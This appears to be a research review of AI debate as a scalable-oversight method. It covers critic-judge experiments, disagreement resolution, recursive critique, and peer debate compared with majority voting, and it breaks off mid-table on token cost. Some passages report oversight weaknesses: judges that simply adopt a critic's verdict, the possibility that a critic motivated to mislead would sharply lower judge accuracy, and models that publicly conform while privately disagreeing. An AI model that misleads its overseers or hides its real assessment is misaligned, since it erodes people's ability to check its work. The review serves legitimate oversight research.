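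Macro-F1 corrects for this by scoring the two classes of answer separately and then averaging the scores. Within a class, precision is the share of the judge's verdicts for that class that are right, and recall is the share of the class that the judge identifies. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The judge working alone endorses 85 answers, 65 of them correct. Its precision on the correct class is 76% and its recall is 93%, which gives an F1 of 0.84. It rejects 15 answers, 10 of them wrong. Its precision on the wrong class is 67% but its recall is 33%, which gives an F1 of 0.44. The average of the two scores, macro-F1, is 0.64. With the critic, the two F1 scores are 0.90 and 0.74, and macro-F1 is 0.82. Macro-F1 rises by more than accuracy does because it gives the 30 wrong answers as much weight as the 70 correct ones.

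If a developer used these verdicts as rewards in training, 20 of the 85 rewarded answers would be wrong without the critic, and 9 of 73 with it. A false endorsement reinforces a bad answer, while a false rejection only withholds a reward from a good one.

### The negative results of February 2026

Elasky and Nakasako first reported that debate mostly made judges worse. GPT-5-mini debated with the smaller GPT-5-nano as judge, and Qwen3-8B debated with Qwen3-4B as judge. The tasks were to write Python functions, which the researchers checked by running tests, and to solve ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a model works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. In some debates one model proposed an answer and another criticised it. In others, two models each proposed an answer and argued over them. The debaters did not have to defend an assigned side, and the judge could call both right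 or both wrong.

The experiments compared debate with consultancy in 16 conditions, which combined two sets of tasks, two pairs of models, two forms of debate, and debaters who either gave their first speech or chose the best of four. Debate was less accurate than consultancy in 11 conditions, equally accurate in 4 and more accurate in 1. In that one, which used ARC-AGI tasks, GPT-5 models, one proposer and the best of four speeches, the judge's accuracy was 80.1% with debate and 75.0% with consultancy. In nearly every condition, the judge did as well or better when shown only the proposed answers, without any speeches.

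The largest losses came when both debaters were wrong. On the programming tasks with two GPT-5-mini proposers, the judge endorsed 30% of wrong answers when it saw the answers alone, 39% after consultancies and 90% after debates. When neither answer was correct, its verdicts were right 62% of the time with consultancy and 11% with debate. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge who watches two confident models answer each other's objections concludes that at least one must be right.

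In May, Elasky and colleagues blamed the 90% figure on faulty tests. They found problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, the source of the programming tasks. One task asked for a series of dates that included both ends of the range. For 1 to 10 January, that is ten dates, but the test required nine. If two debaters both wrote programs that returned ten dates, both would fail the test, and a judge who endorsed them would appear to have made two false endorsements.

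Cases like this probably inflated the figure, although the February study had already used a partly repaired version of the collection. They don't fully explain why debate did worse than consultancy, because both methods faced the same tests. Debate also did worse in some conditions on ARC-AGI, where every puzzle has an exact answer. With GPT-5 models, one proposer and no choice of speeches, judge accuracy was 72.6% with debate and 78.0% with consultancy. The May study used other tasks, so we still don't know how much of debate's disadvantage in February was real.

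### Stronger models and harder tasks

The new experiments used only the proposer-critic form. The critic first agreed or disagreed with the proposer's answer. Each then made two speeches, and the judge decided whether the answer was correct. The baseline was open consultancy with the same proposer and the same answer. The researchers also ran each method without the speeches, so the judge saw either the answer alone or the answer with the critic's opening assessment.

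The May paper covered programming contests and ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the grid puzzles. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added competition mathematics. The table gives the judge's macro-F1 for all eight combinations of models and task.

| Debater and judge | Task | Answer alone | Consultancy | Critic's opening only | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
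| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Mathematics | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
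| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Mathematics | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate beat consultancy in five of the eight rows: both sets of puzzles, the larger Qwen models on both other tasks, and gpt-oss on mathematics. The gains ranged from about 6 to 16 points (hundredths of macro-F1). In the other three rows the difference was not statistically significant.

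The answer-alone column is the more demanding baseline, and one of the five gains disappears when debate is compared with it. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 from the answer alone and 0.746 after a debate, so debate beat consultancy there only because hearing the consultant had made the judge worse. The smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, also did better on mathematics with the answer alone than after a debate. Debate beat both baselines by at least 14 points on the puzzles and, with the larger Qwen models, on programming.

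In those three rows, debate beat consultancy mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. On programming, the larger Qwen judge accepted about 61% of wrong answers after a consultancy and 33% after a debate. For Opus 4.5 on the puzzles, the share fell from about 70% to 47%. Neither judge rejected many more correct answers as a result.

The puzzles also show the effect of one-sided advocacy. When Opus 4.5 judged from the answer alone, it wrongly rejected a correct answer in 21.0% of all cases and wrongly accepted a bad one in 16.0%. After the proposer explained the answer, false rejections fell to 2.5% but false acceptances rose to 27.7%. An explanation makes both correct and wrong rules easier to believe. Adding a critic kept false rejections low, at 0.8%, and reduced false acceptances to 18.5%. That is still slightly above the 16.0% from the answer alone, so this judge gained mainly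 by accepting correct answers it could not have found itself.

Mathematics is a less reliable test than the other two tasks because the researchers could score only the final answer. In pilot debates, Elasky and colleagues saw a critic approve a solution without checking the step its argument depended on. The final number was right, so a judge who accepted the solution would be scored as correct despite having no good reason to accept it.

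### The gap between critic and judge

All the debaters were better at checking answers than at producing them. On their own they solved 60% to 74% of the puzzles and programming problems, but they labelled 76% to 91% of proposed answers correctly. The predictor of where debate would help was whether the critic labelled answers better than the judge could from the answer alone. The debaters' advantage at checking did not predict this, since every pair of models had it.

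In the May experiments, the critic's macro-F1 was about 12 to 19 points above the judge's in the three cases where debate helped. For the smaller Qwen models it was less than a point higher, and the gpt-oss critic did slightly worse than its judge. Judges in the three successful cases ended up within about 3 points of their critics, as they would if they had simply adopted the critics' opinions.

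This suggests that a better judge should gain less from debate, and Elasky and colleagues found this when they varied the judge for the larger Qwen debaters on programming. They gave the same transcripts to Qwen3.5-35B and to Qwen3.5-122B, the model that had done the debating. They also tried a simpler prompt that dropped the original instructions for the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through its own check.

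| Judge and prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original prompt | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 points |
| 35B, simpler prompt | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 points |
| 122B, original prompt | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 points |
| 122B, simpler prompt | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 points (p = 0.12) |

With a simpler prompt, debate hardly changed, and consultancy caught up with it. Half of the original 14-point gain came from a prompt that made the smaller judge worse at evaluating an answer without a critic. Elasky and colleagues therefore treat 7.3 points as the better estimate for these models. They did not repeat the puzzle experiments with the simpler prompt, so the larger gains in those experiments may also depend partly on wording.

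The instruction to be sceptical sometimes led the judge to invent errors. In one debate the proposer and the critic both said, correctly, that a program worked. The judge overruled them, saying that one line would corrupt the last item of a list whenever a variable equalled −1, but the line above it prevented this. Removing the instructions doesn't always help, though. With gpt-oss-20B as the judge, the simpler prompt lowered macro-F1 under all four methods, partly because the judge produced more verdicts in an unreadable format.

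### Judges who verify and judges who summarise

A good critic helps little if the judge ignores the evidence or repeats it without checking. Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review samples of the judges' written reasoning and record whether the judge had checked anything itself, such as by tracing the program or deriving the puzzle's rule. The table shows how often the judge had done its own checking when its verdict was correct.

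| Judge and task | Answer alone | Consultancy | Critic's opening only | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, programming | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus 4.5, puzzles | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B, programming | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B, programming | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The last two judges, which gained nothing from debate, checked less after a critic had spoken. They tended to report what each side had said and then pick one. In one case, a program returned 4 for an input of 0 when it should have returned 1, and the critic named that input. The gpt-oss judge then wrote a table of checks in which the program returned 1 because of a special rule for 0 that didn't exist, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

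From this, Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate needs both a critic who is better than the judge and a judge who tests the critic's claims. Their data cannot show whether one condition would be enough without the other, because both held in three of the five cases and neither held in the other two. Also, no human checked the reviewing model's ratings.

The June results cast doubt on how much the judges' checking protects them. The larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The gpt-oss judge's recall fell from 0.903 to 0.564, and the smallest Qwen judge's from 0.775 to 0.522. Critics probably make their mistakes on harder questions, where judges would score lower anyway. But Elasky and colleagues say that judges are probably often just approving the critic's opinion. A judge can write out its checking and still reach the critic's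 conclusion, especially if both models come from the same family, as they did here, and tend to make the same errors.

Critics' most common mistake is to miss a flaw because they accept the proposer's way of looking at the problem. They wrongly objected to a correct answer in 0.8% to 1.7% of puzzle cases, but in 3.0% to 10.7% of programming cases. One critic traced a correct program but missed that a counter went down at the end of each step, so it got the wrong output. When the proposer pointed out the omission, the critic repeated the same trace. A judge who cannot run the program has to find that error by hand. An invented rule in a puzzle is easier to catch because the judge can check it against several worked examples.

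### What rebuttals add

Almost all of the benefit in these experiments came from the critic's opening assessment, although in the theory of debate the back-and-forth is meant to help by narrowing a dispute to a point the judge can settle. On the three May tasks where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases. On mathematics, both Qwen judges scored slightly lower after the full debate than after the opening alone.

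On programming, the smallest Qwen judge did change its verdicts in response to rebuttals, but its macro-F1 did not improve. It switched from rejecting an answer to accepting it 104 times, and from accepting to rejecting 28 times. Its critic was no better than the judge to begin with, so further argument could add little.

A simpler procedure would therefore work as well for labelling answers to tasks like these. One model answers, another checks the answer once, and the judge reads both. The disputes here may have been short enough to need no narrowing, since one failing input can show that a program is wrong. A long research proposal might need more exchanges. Rebuttals might also matter when models train on the verdicts, which these experiments did not test.

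### Julian Michael's objections

Julian Michael, who led the earlier experiments with human debaters, questioned both the measure and the format in a comment on the June article. Macro-F1 favours a judge whose verdicts are more evenly divided, and a consultant makes judges agree more. Debate could therefore score higher without making anyone better at telling right from wrong. If half the answers are correct, a judge who endorses half of them at random has a macro-F1 of 0.50, and one who endorses 90% at random has 0.40, although both are right half the time. (Michael's comment put the lower figure at 0.18, which exaggerates the problem.)

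In reply, Elasky and colleagues calculated what random verdicts would have scored. On programming, the larger Qwen judge endorsed 79.0% of answers after debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Judges endorsing answers at random at those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487. The difference in endorsement rates therefore accounts for about 1 point of the observed 14-point gain.

They also reported accuracy and balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct answers that the judge endorses and the share of wrong answers that it rejects. A judge that guesses gets 50%, however often it endorses an answer. In the invented example with 100 answers, the critic raises balanced accuracy from 63% to 81%. The next table shows how many percentage points debate added over consultancy.

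| Debater | Task | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Puzzles | +10.8 | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Puzzles | +10.9 | +13.1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Programming | +7.6 | +14.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Programming | +1.3 | +1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +0.6 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Mathematics | +2.5 | +6.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Mathematics | +5.0 | +5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Mathematics | +1.5 | +2.3 |

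The same five gains are statistically significant on both measures, so the choice of macro-F1 did not create them. But it did exaggerate one of them, the gain for the larger Qwen models on mathematics, and Michael's suspicion was largely right about that result. Macro-F1 rose by 15.5 points there, while balanced accuracy rose by 6.3 and plain accuracy by only 2.5.

The objection to the format is harder to answer. Michael wrote that the method "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with extra support, because the critic is free to agree with the proposer, and that research on oversight should test debaters with opposing interests. Elasky and colleagues accept that their debates are not adversarial. They chose the format because it allows a fair comparison with a consultant that also argues for its own answer, and they want to train models under both adversarial and non-adversarial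 rules.

Their results therefore cover only critics who were trying to help, not critics who benefit from misleading the judge. The judges' recall fell sharply when the critic was mistaken, which suggests that a critic with a reason to mislead could make their judgments considerably worse.

### Resolving the disagreement before the verdict

If weak judges are bad at choosing between two arguments, the stronger models could try to settle their disagreement first. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows this idea from human mediation. Two consultants give different answers to a question. In each round, both read the other's argument, identify the claim their disagreement depends on (its crux), and keep their answer or adopt the other one. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, and the judge then reads the discussion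 and answers the question.

The researchers used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which one consultant was right and the other wrong. GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B were the judges. The table gives judge accuracy in per cent, averaged over both judges and three sets of questions. The last column shows how often the better consultant was right before any discussion.

| Consultants | Judge alone | Two separate cases | Debate | Disagreement resolution | Better consultant |
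|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2 | 59.3 | 52.2 | 56.5 | 64.4 |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9 | 54.6 | 46.3 | 67.6 | 64.9 |
| Average | 19.6 | 57.0 | 49.2 | 62.1 | 64.6 |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 points on average, but debate is a weak baseline here. Since one of the two answers was always right, choosing between them at random would have scored 50%. Always accepting the better consultant's first answer would have scored 64.6%, more than any of the methods, although a supervisor would first have to find out which consultant was better.

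The judge also had very little to do with the result. If *R* is the share of discussions in which both consultants end up right, *D* the share in which they still disagree, and *q* the judge's chance of then choosing correctly, judge accuracy is approximately

*R* + *qD*.

The consultants agreed about 98% of the time, so *D* was close to zero. GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Its accuracy as a judge was therefore almost equal to the consultants' accuracy, and it offered no protection when they agreed on a wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap. They assume that the consultants are honest.

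The trap greatly reduced accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, the most difficult of the three sets. Claude's first answers were right on 63.6% of the disputed questions, but after Claude and GPT-4o had talked, judges scored only about 38%. Discussion must often have persuaded the correct consultant to give up its answer. Judges who read the two cases separately scored about 57%. With stronger judges, debate also beat disagreement resolution by about 3 points for this pair of consultants.

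### Criticising the criticism

Critiques of other critiques can also help a judge. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that checking a critique may be easier than writing one, because the critique has already picked out the steps that matter. A first-level critic reads two answers to a question and gives a verdict with reasons. A second-level critic reads the answers and two of these critiques, and so on for higher levels.

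In the first test of this, 32 graduates worked on exam questions. On school mathematics, they were right 66.3% of the time when they answered directly, 82.5% when they judged two answers and 90.6% when they judged two critiques. A third level of judging raised accuracy to 93.8%. On an English exam, accuracy over the same four steps rose from 49.1% to 58.1%, 60.9% and 67.2%.

Each level uses the work of several people, so it should be compared with a vote among the same number of people. A second-level critique takes about as much effort as five direct answers. On the mathematics questions, a vote over five direct answers was right 81.8% of the time, and a vote over first-level critiques with the same total effort was right 86.6% of the time. The second level was 4 points better than the best vote on mathematics. On the other four exams its advantage was under 2 points, and with only 64 questions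 per exam, 2 points is little more than one question.

People then judged the work of Qwen2.5-72B on questions they found difficult. They got 43.8% of the mathematics questions right working alone, 68.8% with two of the model's answers to compare, 70.3% with its critiques of those answers, and 65.6% with a further layer of critique. The model's own first answers were right 63.3% of the time. Most of the improvement came from seeing a stronger model's answers, and the deeper layers of critique had no consistent effect.

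When models did all the criticising, extra layers of critique helped little or not at all. On questions that Qwen2.5-14B usually got wrong, its first-level critiques found the right answer 55.5% of the time if one of the two answers they were given was correct, and 1.1% of the time if neither was. Its third-level critiques did so 52.3% and 1.3% of the time. When both answers were wrong, Gemma 2 9B found the right one more often at the first level, 13.6% of the time, but only 2.7% of the time at the third. These are small, older models, but they fail in the same situation as the judges in the February debates. Each further layer mostly chose among the answers it received, and was almost never right when all of them were wrong.

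## Peer debate among models, compared with voting

Peer debate ends in a vote rather than a judge's verdict, so any gain in accuracy must come from the exchange or the vote. Answers can be put to a vote without debate, so the relevant baseline is self-consistency, which takes the most common answer among several sampled independently from one model.

### The procedure

1. Each model answers the question without seeing the others' work.
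2. A program copies the other models' answers, with their reasoning, into each model's next prompt and asks for an updated answer.
3. Each model writes a new answer. The program repeats the exchange for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The most common answer in the last round becomes the group's answer.

Du and colleagues describe two copies of ChatGPT working out how many gems are in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy correctly calculated 140 rubies, 280 emeralds and 595 gems in all. The other set up its algebra wrongly and answered 225. After reading the correct solution, it accepted the 140 rubies but subtracted 35 from the number of emeralds and answered 560. After a second exchange, it answered 595.

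The wording of the prompt affects how easily models give way. Du and colleagues found the copies rather "agreeable", perhaps because of their training on human feedback. Prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

### The 2023 claim and a larger vote

Du and colleagues reported that debate clearly beat the alternatives. The table gives answer accuracy in per cent.

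| Method | Arithmetic | School word problems |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 67.0 | 77.0 |
| One answer, then self-review | 72.1 | 75.0 |
| Vote over three answers | 69.0 | 81.0 |
| Debate among three copies | 81.8 | 85.0 |

In some cases, every copy of the model started with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one after debating, which a vote over the first answers could not have done.

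The comparison with voting was uneven, though, because the three debating copies each answered once and revised twice, producing nine answers, while the vote had only three. There were also only 100 word problems, and with standard errors of about 4 points, debate's 4-point lead over the vote could easily be due to chance.

Huang and colleagues repeated the test on all 1,319 word problems with the same prompts and a version of GPT-3.5, using the same number of answers for voting as for debate. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time.

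| Answers generated | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | – |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% |

When both methods used nine answers, voting scored more than 5 points higher than debate, and the second round of debate had not improved the score. Huang and colleagues conclude that debate, like voting, finds the answer that a model's attempts agree on, but the models reach agreement through discussion instead of a count.

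### Why the exchange may change nothing on average

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) ran debates among five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions. Their vote counted only the five answers the copies gave before debating.

| Model | One answer | Vote over five | Debate, two rounds | Debate, five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

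For Qwen, the gap between voting and debate comes almost entirely from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. On the other six sets, both methods averaged about 73%. For Llama, the vote stayed 2.5 points ahead even with arithmetic excluded. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the vote scored 94.3% on school word problems and two rounds of debate scored 94.0%.

To explain why debate adds so little, Choi and colleagues compare each copy's belief to an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The copy answers by drawing a ball at random. After reading the group's answers, including its own, it adds one ball of the matching colour for each answer.

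Suppose five copies each start with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so that each is right 60% of the time. On average, three of their five answers will be right. Each urn then holds six right balls out of ten, which is still 60%. If four answers happen to be right, the share rises to 70%, and if only two are, it falls to 50%. In general, take a copy that is right with probability *p*, has *S* balls in its urn and reads *n* answers. Its expected chance of being right after the exchange is

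(*Sp* + *np*) / (*S* + *n*) = *p*.

This quantity is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value. Debate can move a group towards the truth or away from it, but these movements cancel out over many questions. Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of the five copies from round to round and found that it stayed roughly flat, as the martingale model predicts.

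Flat individual accuracy can still mean a worse vote, because copies that have read one another's answers make more of the same mistakes. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, put this into a formula. In their bound on the vote's error, *N* answers with correlation *ρ* are worth only

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, five answers are worth 1.7. The first vote, before anyone has read anything, gets the most out of the group.

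The martingale result assumes that a copy counts how many peers gave each answer and ignores their arguments. It also assumes that each copy's belief matches the average belief of the copies it reads, as it does when identical copies all read one another. Debate could improve accuracy if right answers carried more weight than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues tested this by locking in any right answer as soon as a copy gave it, which raised Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds from 71% to 83%. This method requires knowing the right answers. In versions that don't, copies either kept any answer that matched the majority or switched to the majority's answer 30% of the time. These debates averaged 75% to 76%, better than ordinary debate but below the plain vote's 76.9%.

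Giving the copies different roles had mixed effects. On medical exam questions, a group that included a "doctor" and a "psychologist" scored 84.2% after two rounds of debate and 82.4% by vote. On word problems, a group with a "lawyer" and an "economist" scored 80.3% by debate and 93.7% by vote.

In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) prove that, by contrast, debate beats the initial vote under two assumptions. The first is that at least one initial answer rests on a correct understanding of the question. The second is that answers are independent of one another once that understanding is fixed. They admit that the second assumption may fail if models copy one another, which is common in debate. Their experiments, in which groups of models assessed answers, had mixed results. Debate raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 77.8%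 to 81.8% on one benchmark and lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 81.8% to 74.0% on another.

### How a correct minority disappears

Five copies of a model might disagree on the earlier question about a price that rises by 20% and then falls by 20%. Suppose three answer that the price is back where it began, and two answer correctly that it is 4% lower. The majority vote is wrong, so debate could help on this question.

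In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how GPT-4o responds in such groups. They showed four peer answers, some of them right, to each copy that had started out wrong.

| Right answers among four peers | Accuracy after reading them |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

In the price example, each of the three mistaken copies sees two right answers and two wrong ones, so by these figures it has a 61.2% chance of correcting itself. Assuming the copies decide independently, the group's final vote is right 94% of the time if both of the initially correct copies hold their position, 67% if one gives way, and 23% if both do. If only one copy had been right at the start, the group would have at most a 10% chance. By contrast, in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), models that started in a correct majority ended with the right answer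 more than 97% of the time.

Copies with the right answer may give way because of conformity, the tendency to go along with a majority. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, calculate when a small correct minority will grow. A model that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway with probability *c*, and when it does so it also adopts that answer privately with probability *a*. Otherwise it states its own view, and open disagreement leads models to reconsider. Let *γ* be the net rate at which reconsidering moves them towards the right answer. When nearly everyone is wrong, each round multiplies the correct minority by

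1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ*.

The minority grows if *c*, the share of the time that models hide their disagreement, is below *γ*/(*γ* + *a*). When *a* is 0.5 and *γ* is 0.6, this threshold is 55%. With those values, the minority grows by 27% a round if models hide their disagreement 30% of the time, and shrinks by 28% a round if they hide it 80% of the time.

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine models on a task in which each model held different clues. To find a model's private answer, they asked it the same question separately and told it that nobody would see the reply. Models told to answer honestly hid less disagreement and gained more from discussion, while models told to value cohesion gained less. Reasoning models hid less than others but were quicker to adopt the majority's answer privately, and their groups did better with reasoning switched off. Making four models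 always state their private answer clearly improved only GPT-4o-mini's groups, because the other three models already said in public what they said in private.

*Silent Dissent* (2026) looks for internal disagreement in models that give in to their peers. Scripted peers unanimously gave a wrong answer to a question that takes two steps of recall. When the models' own earlier answers were hidden or removed, all four models that gave in still internally represented the intermediate fact behind their original answer. Hiding that answer also raised the rate at which Qwen3.5-4B gave in from 8% to 89%, so leaving a model's previous answer out of a debate prompt may by itself cause much of the conformity.

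Models can also change their answers without conforming to their peers. When Hao and colleagues asked five copies of GPT-4o to reconsider 1,040 questions on which they had disagreed, without showing them any other answers, 37% of the answers changed. Individual copies were more accurate after reading their peers' full reasoning (45.9%) than after reconsidering alone (42.2%). But over all 4,900 questions in the study, the group's vote was right 77.35% of the time in both cases. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the peers' reasoning corrected the vote on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107.

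A correct minority could also win if models gave more weight to confident answers and confidence tracked accuracy. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that, in the urn model, this would make accuracy tend to rise. But models' stated confidence may be a poor guide to accuracy. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models debated policy in pairs and privately estimated their chances of winning. The average estimate rose from 73% after the opening speeches to 83% at the end, although only one side can win. Stated confidence may be more reliable in peer debate, where models are trying to find the answer rather than win.

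Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so when most of them are wrong, often none is right. Among the GPT-4o copies that started out wrong and kept their answer when they reconsidered alone, 49% had no peer with the right answer.

### Supplying the right answer and recognising it

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, build their account on this point. At least one model has to supply the right answer, and the group then has to recognise it when the vote would not. They call the share of questions on which some first answer is right but the vote is wrong the recoverable headroom, *H*. Debate's gain over the initial vote is

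*HR* + *NI* − *VL*.

Here *R* is the share of the headroom that debate recovers. *N* is the share of questions on which every first answer is wrong, and *I* is the share of those that debate gets right. *V* is the share of questions that the vote gets right, and *L* is the share of those that debate changes to a wrong answer.

In one test, four variants of Qwen3-4B answered 300 exam questions, and their initial vote was right on 72.3%. On a further 11.7%, the vote was wrong but at least one model had the right answer. Debate corrected the answer on 5.3% of the questions from this second group and on 0.7% that every model had got wrong, but it lost 2.0% that the vote had got right. Accuracy therefore rose by 4 points to 76.3%.

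To supply more right answers, the researchers made hundreds of variants of a model by adding small random changes to its parameters. They then picked four that together covered as many practice questions as possible, instead of the four with the best individual scores. They tried two ways of picking the four, one using the known answers to the practice questions and the other using only how much the variants agreed.

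To help with recognition, they prompt each model to verify its previous answer against its peers' answers and, before answering again, to write a short note on "the single most important agreement or disagreement that affects correctness". Debates with this prompt averaged 78.17%, about the same as the 78.10% for debates with an ordinary instruction to compare solutions and revise if needed.

The next table compares debate with a vote over 20 answers from the unchanged model, averaged over eight sets of questions.

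| Method | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Vote over 20 answers | 71.6% | 58.2% |
| Debate among identical copies | 74.8% | 60.1% |
| Debate among variants picked by agreement | 76.2% | 61.5% |
| Debate among variants picked with known answers | 77.0% | 62.6% |

With Qwen, most of debate's lead over voting comes from a single set of 60 questions on morals, where the vote scored 30% and the debates between 50% and 73%. Without that set, the vote averages 77.5% and the three forms of debate 78.3%, 78.1% and 77.6%. Debate among identical copies also scored unstably on the morals questions, with 50% at first and an average of 68% when the researchers ran the debates five more times. They did not rerun the vote. With OLMo, every form of debate did worse than the vote on both sets of mathematics problems.

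Comparing votes before and after debate gives better evidence that the exchange itself can help. For Qwen, over five sets of questions, the vote's accuracy rose from 76.1% before debate to 78.2% after five rounds, as debate turned some correct minorities into majorities. But it eliminated more correct minorities than it turned into majorities, and the share of questions on which at least one model had the right answer fell from 84.0% to 79.3%. The four models agreed unanimously on 66% of questions at the start and 96% at the end.

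It is harder to tell whether models recognise a good argument or only notice what their peers concluded. Zhao and colleagues showed a model right and wrong explanations of equal length, with the stated answers removed. The right explanations moved its probabilities further towards the right answer than the wrong ones did, which suggests that the model was somewhat sensitive to the argument itself. The effect was much less visible in what the models wrote. Three short messages endorsing the right answer raised accuracy from 32.5% to 65.5%, but when the messages withheld the answer, accuracy was 31.5%. In Hao and colleagues' study, 487 answers changed only after a copy of the model had read its peers' reasoning. Of these changes, 30% corrected an error and 34% introduced one.

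A minority with the right answer has a better chance of persuading the others on the price question than on most questions, because it can point to a step that anyone can check: the cut is a fifth of 120, which is 24. A minority that correctly remembers a fact has no such step to point to.

### Training models to debate

Liu and colleagues add a term to the urn model for "private critique", a model's own assessment of the arguments it reads. If this assessment favours the right answer more strongly than the model's current belief does, accuracy rises from round to round instead of staying flat. Each round adds less than the one before, because new balls change the proportions less as the urn fills. The answers also grow more alike, which weakens the vote. These effects would explain why accuracy in debates often peaks after a round or two.

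Their method trains a model to make this assessment. The model first writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem. The program picks one solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common, and shows the model both in random order. The model then writes several new solutions. Training rewards correct final answers in both stages, so the model learns both to solve problems alone and to choose between conflicting solutions.

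The comparison models went through reinforcement learning on the same problems but without the debate stage. Five copies then debated for one round on four sets of competition problems. The table shows the accuracy of their vote before and after the debate.

| Model | Trained to solve alone | Also trained on self-debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8% → 33.6% | 34.1% → 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8% → 52.9% | 54.2% → 57.7% |
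| Qwen3-8B | 54.2% → 53.6% | 56.7% → 61.6% |

When models had been trained only to solve problems alone, prompting them to debate improved very little on voting. After self-debate training, the same kind of debate added as much as 4.9 points. On the easiest test set, however, debate lowered the trained 4-billion-parameter model's score from 87.0% to 85.9%.

These gains also come from comparing ten written answers in debate with five. The trained 8-billion-parameter model averaged 65.0% without debate, using a vote over 32 answers on three of the sets and four answers on the other, compared with 61.6% after debating. On those three sets, the vote used more than three times as many answers as the debate, so the result does not show which method would score higher with ten answers each.

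Training can also target conformity directly, but it has to be selective. When Hao and colleagues made copies more resistant to their peers in general, the copies rejected good corrections along with bad ones, and accuracy did not measurably improve. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) trains models to choose which peers to take into account. On competition mathematics with Qwen3-8B, the share of correct minority members that switched to the majority's wrong answer fell from 51.4% in ordinary debate to 18.3%, and accuracy rose from 76.3% to 85.0%. On school word problems, the share fell from 43.3% to 12.5%, but accuracy rose only from 93.5% to 94.0%, since ordinary debate had left few errors to correct.

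## Generation length: accuracy at equal token cost

A debate that produces nine answers generates about as many tokens as nine independent answers, but the debaters also have to read one another's answers. A comparison that matches only the number of answers leaves out those input tokens.

### What each method writes and reads

Suppose a question takes *q* tokens and every answer, including its reasoning, takes *a*. In self-correction, the model revises for *R* rounds after its first answer, rereading the question and its latest draft each time. In peer debate, *N* models answer and then revise for *R* rounds, each reading its own last answer and those of *K* others. When a critic helps a judge, the critique takes *k* tokens and the verdict *v*. The methods use roughly these amounts, not counting prompt instructions.

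| Method | Tokens written | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| One chain-of-thought | *a* | *q* |
| Vote over *S* answers | *Sa* | *Sq* |
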